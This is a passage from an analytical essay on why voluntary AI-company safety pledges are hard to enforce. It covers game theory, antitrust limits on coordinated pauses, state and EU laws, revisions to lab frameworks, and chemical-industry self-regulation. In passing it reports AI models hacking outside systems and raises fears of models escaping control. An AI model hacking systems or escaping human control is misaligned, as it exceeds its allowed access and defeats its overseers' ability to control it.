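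OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was a more serious case. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, OpenAI squeezed its internal safety testing into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Five US senators then wrote to Sam Altman to ask how the company was meeting its safety commitments. OpenAI had promised to test its models before release but hadn't said for how long, so a week of testing arguably fulfilled the promise.

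Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the early version as experimental, but did not publish a safety report on it until three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The Seoul commitments did not set up a body that could have settled the dispute.

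In each case the company had a defense, and the wording of the pledge usually made it at least arguable. This lowers q in the formula, because rivals have to see what a company did and also agree that it was a breach. If rivals have a 50% chance of seeing the act and a 40% chance of then agreeing that it was a breach, q is only 0.2, which is enough to deter a breach at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.5.

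### Staff, customers and investors

Employees can punish a company by leaving. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. He joined Anthropic, a rival, the same month. Dario Amodei relies on this kind of pressure in his "Race to the Top", where recruits reward responsible companies and other companies copy them.

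But resignations don't punish only broken pledges. Anthropic also lost a researcher, Jacob Coxon, in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said he left partly because AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone within a few years. That is an objection to developing AI at all, and a company can't avoid it by keeping its promises. The people most likely to resign over a broken safety pledge are also the most likely to have argued against breaking it, so their departure may make the next breach easier.

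Recruits can send misleading signals too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that candidates will praise Anthropic's safety practices to seem like a good fit, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. He doesn't expect this to do much harm. He is more concerned that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate", so a race to match it would still leave the industry unsafe.

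Examples of investors or customers punishing a company for a broken pledge are harder to find. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. The hacking was already public, so OpenAI evidently did not expect it to deter investors. The customers who sued in September 2026 objected to a planned slowdown rather than a lack of caution.

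### When the law applies

Breaking a voluntary pledge can have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 without a fine by agreeing to an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. An AI company that told customers it had tested a model when it hadn't could face a similar case.

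The FTC must also show that the deception was likely to affect consumers' choices. This is easier for a claim on a product page than for a promise to the White House that most customers have never read. A company that merely fails to keep a vague promise may also not have deceived anyone.

Securities law protects investors against false statements that matter to the value of a company's shares. It applies most strictly to a prospectus, such as the one in which Anthropic disclosed its training delay. But courts often dismiss general statements about a company's values as too vague to mislead an investor. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it hard for shareholders to claim later that they hadn't known of the risks. Investors also usually need a financial loss to sue, so they would usually have no case if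 a company broke its pledge, got ahead of its rivals and saw its shares rise.

If careless development injures someone, the victim may be able to sue for negligence. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants any new AI law to preserve this liability. Both men think liability can't ensure safety on its own. It applies only after harm has occurred, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

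Three newer sets of rules deal with safety pledges more directly:

| Rules | What a large developer must do | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious safety incidents; make no materially false statements about its compliance | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
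| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models; signing the code is a voluntary way to show that it complies | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

California's SB 53 changes the status of safety frameworks most clearly, because a company that promised in Seoul to write one now has to follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. In the EU, Meta refused to sign the code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act's requirements apply to both companies anyway. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

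The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California would hardly matter to the same company if breaking its framework let it release a profitable model a week earlier. The company would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit, and the documents it could reveal, than about the California fine.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, invoked the California law against OpenAI, alleging that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. This dispute resembles the earlier ones, except that a state official can now challenge the company's answer in court.

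Laws like SB 53 give a company a legal reason to follow its own framework, which makes the framework more informative to rivals. But these laws may also discourage companies from promising much, because a company that is penalized only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weak ones.

### A morally binding accord

The 2026 Accord contains no penalty. It is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times points out, though the text allows for later laws or regulations based on it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

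A moral obligation can still deter a breach, as in Bicchieri's account of social norms. Zuckerberg, Amodei and the other signatories will have to deal with one another for years, and none of them wants to be the first to let down a president who has called the agreement almost a constitution. A signatory that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could also be liable under ordinary laws against deception.

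It is less clear that Trump would punish a company for being careless. The White House has plenty of informal power over the signatories, since it influences federal contracts, chip exports and regulation. But Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A company might reasonably expect more trouble from him for slowing down than for cutting a test short. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reports, but he hasn't explained how it would work.

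Supporters of self-policing have reasonable arguments. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step, because companies could act faster than legislators and adapt more easily, and policymakers could see prototype rules in use. Shannon Kellogg of Amazon said the commitments had been a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. Han and colleagues' model also supports some caution about general rules, since regulators who don't yet know how dangerous a technology is may punish harmless conduct.

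The critics mostly accept that pledges are useful for a while. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said that companies had adopted the trappings of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He added that even when companies said they had tested their models thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the tests had covered.

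The disagreement is largely about timing and about which promises self-policing can support. Self-policing worked tolerably well for getting companies to publish frameworks, where breaches are obvious and keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. It is much harder to enforce a promise to hold back a valuable model, where the main parties that could punish a breach are an administration that dismisses the danger and rivals that may not be allowed to act together.

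### Why rivals may not punish together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are usually illegal per se, which means the companies' reasons don't matter. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

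Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to illustrate the problem. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells other developers, who stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is greater, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk.

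Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause reliable. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove to a court that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A good safety reason may not protect the companies from liability. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

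Joint punishment of a defector would raise a similar problem, because antitrust law is also hostile to group boycotts. Nvidia supplies chips to the rest of the industry, and Google rents computing power to some of its rivals. If the signatories persuaded both to cut off a company that had broken the Accord, they could slow that company considerably, much as the punishers do in Han and colleagues' model. But in 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress manufacturers that refused to supply shops selling copied designs. The guild had its own investigators, tribunals and fines, and the court rejected its argument that it was only protecting its members from copying.

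If B breaks its pledge, A can still decide independently to speed up, because doing so involves no agreement. The law therefore allows the crudest punishment, a general race, but makes it risky for companies to agree on a punishment that would hurt only the defector.

Companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages they caused. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even the fear of a case may prevent useful cooperation. Felstead suggests that antitrust concerns may be why OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their 2025 tests of each other's systems. If so, the law may also be making breaches harder to detect.

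### The lawsuit over pacing

Six days after the September endorsements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they argue a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They are seeking triple damages on behalf of other subscribers nationwide. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could kill everyone, and says this is why private agreements between for-profit companies shouldn't control its safety. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware.

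The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On this reading, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. The complaint also treats Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

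A public promise that names a specific limit, followed by public acceptance, is a good way to create shared expectations, but it is also good evidence of an agreement. The September exchange was probably too vague to serve either purpose well, so the companies' lawyers can argue that the four leaders never agreed on anything. A company that learns from this case may keep its next promise vague or avoid mentioning its rivals.

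### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reports. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they didn't need a waiver to do so. Business Today adds that the three companies were working on an industry standards body, and that Altman had reportedly told staff it would have to happen without relying on the US government to lead.

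Lehane and Amodei disagree partly because they are discussing different activities. Lehane's talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing development, according to Bloomberg's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked AI progress. Lehane is probably right about exchanging warnings and test methods, and Amodei is probably right that an agreement to slow down would need government help.

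Officials have been more willing to accept the first kind of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful model for AI safety information but doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any leading lab with a concern to discuss it. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate over a waiver.

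A broad exemption has much less support. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express. He thought they might be trying to protect themselves from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, told an interviewer that genuine collaboration on safety doesn't need an exemption, Mondaq reports.

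Reassurance from officials would not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies choose not to. An existing law on joint research limits damages and lets companies defend their cooperation by pointing to its benefits, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead explains. The Accord doesn't help much either, because it only calls for voluntary action.

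Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Under such a law, a company could warn its rivals that one of its models had escaped, but it would still be legally risky for them all to agree to stop.

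## What happens when pledges are conditional or rewritten

A lab that can't count on anyone to punish a rival's breach can still protect itself with a conditional commitment, a promise to be careful only if the rival is careful too. Since 2025, several AI companies have moved towards such commitments, mostly by rewriting safety frameworks that had required more of the company regardless of what its rivals did.

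### "I will if you will"

In the labs' prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race, while a lab that is careful alone gets 0. Suppose each lab can sign a binding promise to be careful, which takes effect only if the other lab signs it too. If either refuses, both race.

| | B signs | B refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signs | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

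Signing never leaves a lab worse off than refusing, and the lab gains 2 if the other signs too. So A should sign even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that B will. Without the contract, no amount of trust would make A careful in this game.

A conditional pledge has to depend on the other lab's promise, not its conduct. If A promises to be careful provided that B is careful, and B promises the same about A, both labs keep their word if both are careful, but also if both race. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed how to define conditional commitments without this circularity. They proved that in a two-player game, such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure without the other's cooperation.

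For the labs, that minimum is 2 each, so a deal where both are always careful is possible. So is a deal where A is always careful and B races a quarter of the time, which gives A an average of 3 and B 4.25. A would prefer that deal to a race, and B might hold out for it. Conditional promises can remove the need for trust, but the labs may still have to bargain over terms.

All of this depends on the promise being binding and checkable. If it isn't binding, signing doesn't change either lab's incentives, and both still race. If it is binding but A can't tell whether B has bound itself, A has to trust B again. Suppose B appears to have signed, but with probability f its signature isn't binding. A gets 4(1 − f) on average by signing and 2 by refusing, so it should sign only if f is below 1/2.

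A contract the labs could enforce in court would solve much of this problem, but a formal agreement to hold back products is the kind most exposed to antitrust law.

### Waiting for enough signatures

An assurance contract extends the idea to larger groups by taking effect only once enough parties have signed. Kickstarter, for example, charges a project's backers only if their pledges reach the target.

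Suppose the six signatories of the 2026 Accord had instead signed a binding contract to be careful, valid only if all six signed. No company would have needed the 92% confidence in each of the others that the stag hunt payoffs require when companies decide independently. But any one of them could have blocked the contract by refusing to sign. If five signatures were enough, one company could stay out and race while the others held back, and each might hope to be that company.

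Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a single signature changes nothing. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser pay a small bonus to those who signed if the contract fails. For the two labs, a bonus of 0.1 would give A a payoff of 2.1 for signing when B refuses, so A would do better to sign whatever B did.

Most conditional pledges in AI depend on evidence of how rivals behave rather than on whether they have signed, which makes the pledges much more fragile. Suppose six labs each promise to be careful as long as they have convincing evidence that the other five are. All six are careful, and each has a 95% chance of producing evidence that convinces the rest. The chance that all six succeed is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 74%. About a quarter of the time, at least one lab fails to convince the others, which frees them to race. That lab can then race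 too, because it no longer has evidence that the others are careful.

The effect of a conditional pledge depends heavily on what it requires when a lab has no evidence about the other lab's behavior. Suppose two labs each promise to be careful unless they have proof that the other is racing. Both then stay careful while they know nothing about each other. If they instead promise to be careful only once they have proof that the other is careful, both can race while each waits for the other to go first.

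### Coordinated pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a narrower pause later that year. Theirs is the scheme that Felstead uses to illustrate the antitrust problem, and it has five steps:

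1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
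4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let one auditor test everyone's models, or pause because the law requires it.

In the voluntary version, the developer whose model fails takes the greatest risk, because it stops at step 2 and finds out only at step 3 whether anyone will join it. It also has to decide how to tell the others. A public post or a message from a shared auditor would make the failure common knowledge, but separate emails would not.

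Alaga and Schuett did not specify how dangerous a capability must be to start a pause, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. A rival would need to know both to predict which labs would pause. They also cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is good evidence that experts think labs should pause, but not that labs expect one another to do so.

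After OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a simpler arrangement in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Anthropic would have released no new models at its top two levels until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or another company caught up. Both companies could have easily checked compliance, because releases are public. Anthropic would have held back by default, without waiting for proof of what other companies were doing. But the arrangement would have covered only releases, so both companies could have kept building stronger models for their own use.

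### Anthropic's offer to pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's research and policy arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argued that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. If there were systems for verifying a pause, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

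Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same circumstances, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides disputes. Favaro and Clark cited the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify such agreements, but training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They added that the infrastructure and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

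The offer implies that Anthropic sees itself in a stag hunt, since it would rather stop with everyone else than carry on alone. But Favaro and Clark also warned of an enormous incentive to cheat, because whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead. That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic may think that it would honor a joint pause but some of its rivals would not, in which case it has good reason to insist on verification.

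Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that other companies and officials responded coolly. David Sacks suggested that Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its position. Industry analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or gain time for its own development. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering three days before the essay appeared, and released two new models five days after.

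Releasing the models didn't break the offer, since nobody else had paused. But the offer placed no limit on Anthropic until someone built the verification systems, and a company that never intended to pause could have made the same offer just as safely. Fudan University objects that Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to take part. The word "expect" supports this objection, because a company can expect to do something and later change its mind without breaking a promise.

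Dario Amodei made the offer harder to interpret in November by repeating his view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He may have meant that a pause is infeasible today, because nobody can verify one. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June essay. WPXI also quotes him as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is another conditional promise, but the condition is Anthropic's own belief, which rivals can't observe.

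### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The conditions in companies' safety frameworks matter more for now, because these are the policies developers say they follow. OpenAI added a condition about rivals in April 2025, announcing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Its reason was that a careless release elsewhere would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, for example, OpenAI prevents less harm by making its own model refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the change only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

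- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. One worry is that the least careful developer could lead others to lower their standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could then cut its own to 5 and still be more careful than the rival.

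The clause is less dangerous if other developers adopt it too. A company that follows it can't be the first to lower its safeguards, so only a developer that has made no such promise can start a downward spiral. OpenAI's safeguards also stay in place while it has no evidence about its rivals. The weak point is that OpenAI itself decides whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable and whether its own are still better.

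Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions OpenAI set for lowering its requirements don't apply to this judgement.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest capability level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still unfinished after OpenAI concluded that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level for hacking. OpenAI was also introducing stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards at the time, so its practice was becoming stricter than its published framework. In late September it published guidelines for judging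 the safety of training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but it was still working on a framework to codify them. During those months, a rival that relied on the published framework would have been using a document that OpenAI considered out of date.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, calls the new version the most significant update yet.

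Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

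The argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But each lab may believe this about itself, as Felstead points out, and if they all acted on that belief, no lab would stop.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. An appendix describes three situations in which the conduct or progress of competitors would place further demands on it:

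| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
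| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or discloses too little for others to judge how careful it is. That is probably the most likely case, and the one where a promise to hold back would matter most. The second promise depends on every relevant competitor, so a single doubtful company can release Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

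OpenAI and Anthropic therefore act differently when they don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has done worse. Anthropic isn't bound to meet the stricter industry-wide standard until it has strong evidence that its rivals meet it, or that it is well ahead of them. If every developer made the same promise about the industry-wide standard, each could wait indefinitely for evidence that the others were meeting it.

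Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. In April it clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks, which suggests that it meant what it said. In another revision, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, more say over outside reviews.

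Some revisions changed when the conditional promises apply without changing their wording. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In February, the working definition of that threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The clarified threshold may be a better measure of danger, but a rival who read only the appendix would have missed that Anthropic had narrowed when its first two promises apply.

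### Google's condition

Google DeepMind made its framework conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. It presented its safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, it set no test for when others had done too little, so rivals can see that Google might take fewer precautions than it recommends, but not when it would do so.

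Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has since raised the same difficulty as Anthropic. Semafor reports that in early 2026 he and Amodei both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise entirely in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford, who recounts the reversal, allows that the change may have been justified, but sees a pattern of companies making bold commitments under public scrutiny and quietly withdrawing them when their interests shift.

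Wildeford also notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If the leading developers weaken their policies and practices together, each may find it easier to argue that it took reasonable care.

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic received the most criticism, partly because people had expected more of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any lab were worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

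That question matters more to rivals than whether Anthropic technically broke its word. In a stag hunt, Anthropic's old promise was one of the few that could have given rivals a reason to be careful, because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. Rivals can still learn from the new policy that Anthropic would like to be careful along with them, but they no longer have much reason to expect it to go first.

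On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a broader attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement doesn't name the pledges, but Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the signatories have questioned the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and points to the removal of the promise to pause.

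It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened that promise, but not that it did so quietly, because it published the new policy with an explanation and a record of its changes. The criticism would apply better to the July change in the definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic also disclosed but few people outside the field are likely to have noticed.

The statement's signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. They also include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI faster. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead. The statement may therefore damage trust in Anthropic's promises without strengthening any shared expectation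 that AI companies should keep their promises.

### What a rival can still rely on

Anthropic argues that it never meant its policy to be fixed. A company learns more about the risks and its competitors, and if it no longer intends to follow a rule, it is better to say so than to leave the rule in place. This argument has some force. Suppose lab B has privately decided that it won't hold back alone, but leaves its old promise on its website. In the stag hunt, lab A might trust the promise, be careful and get 0. If B rewrites the promise openly, A knows to race and gets 2.

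Rivals also all learn of a public revision at once, and each knows that the others have seen it, so the companies can all lose confidence together. If A would have been careful because of B's old promise, and B would then have been careful too, the revision lowers each company's payoff by 2. Accurate expectations are better than false ones, but expecting a race, even accurately, doesn't help the companies cooperate.

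The critics' argument is strongest for promises about the future. Suppose A is 90% sure that B would keep its present pledge if B never rewrote it, but sees a 20% chance each year that B will weaken it. A can then be 88% sure that B will be careful with a release next month, but only 46% sure for a release in three years. For releases more than about 16 months away, A's confidence is below the 2/3 it needs.

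Revisable pledges can therefore support cooperation on the tests companies run this month, but they do much less to support a promise to hold back a model that nobody has built yet. Anthropic withdrew such a promise before it had forced the company to stop.

Companies could make their pledges more dependable, while keeping the right to change them, by promising advance notice. The missile treaty that Favaro and Clark cited let either side withdraw, but only after six months' notice. AI companies offer no similar notice period. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so its rivals may get no warning. California's SB 53 gives a large developer up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

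If B promised 90 days' notice before weakening its safeguards, A could rely on the existing rule for at least that long, provided it trusted B to honour the notice period. B could drop that promise too, but anyone could detect this by comparing the date of the announcement with the date of the change.

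## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

AI developers have made safety pledges only since 2023, too short a time to show how such promises hold up. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and geneticists tried to regulate themselves decades earlier, and their results differed greatly.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, including ones for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

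Companies had to set up programmes but could choose their own targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

For years hardly anyone could see who was complying. Each company assessed itself annually, and its chief executive signed the result. At first only the consultant who added up the figures knew how individual members were doing, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board decided to give the names of laggards to one of its committees, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association says it has never expelled anyone, though some companies reportedly resigned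 under pressure.

King and Lenox could test the code's effect on pollution because federal law made plants report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

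Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the study period, but after 1990 only companies outside the code improved at a faster rate than before. King and Lenox think outsiders couldn't tell careful members from careless ones, so a careless company could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

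It is fairly clear that members didn't improve faster than other companies, but less clear that the code slowed them down. A company whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce might join to learn from others, and would then improve slowly with or without the code. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left partway through, so it could easily miss a real effect.

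*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) addresses this problem by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but shouldn't by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Using data up to 2001, the paper estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier draft found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The method also assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant.

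The same two researchers found much better results for accidents. By one method, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction, and by another it prevented about 0.7. The results may be better than those for pollution because companies already wanted to prevent accidents. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and makes the news, whereas few people notice if emissions fall more slowly than they should.

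### Bringing in auditors

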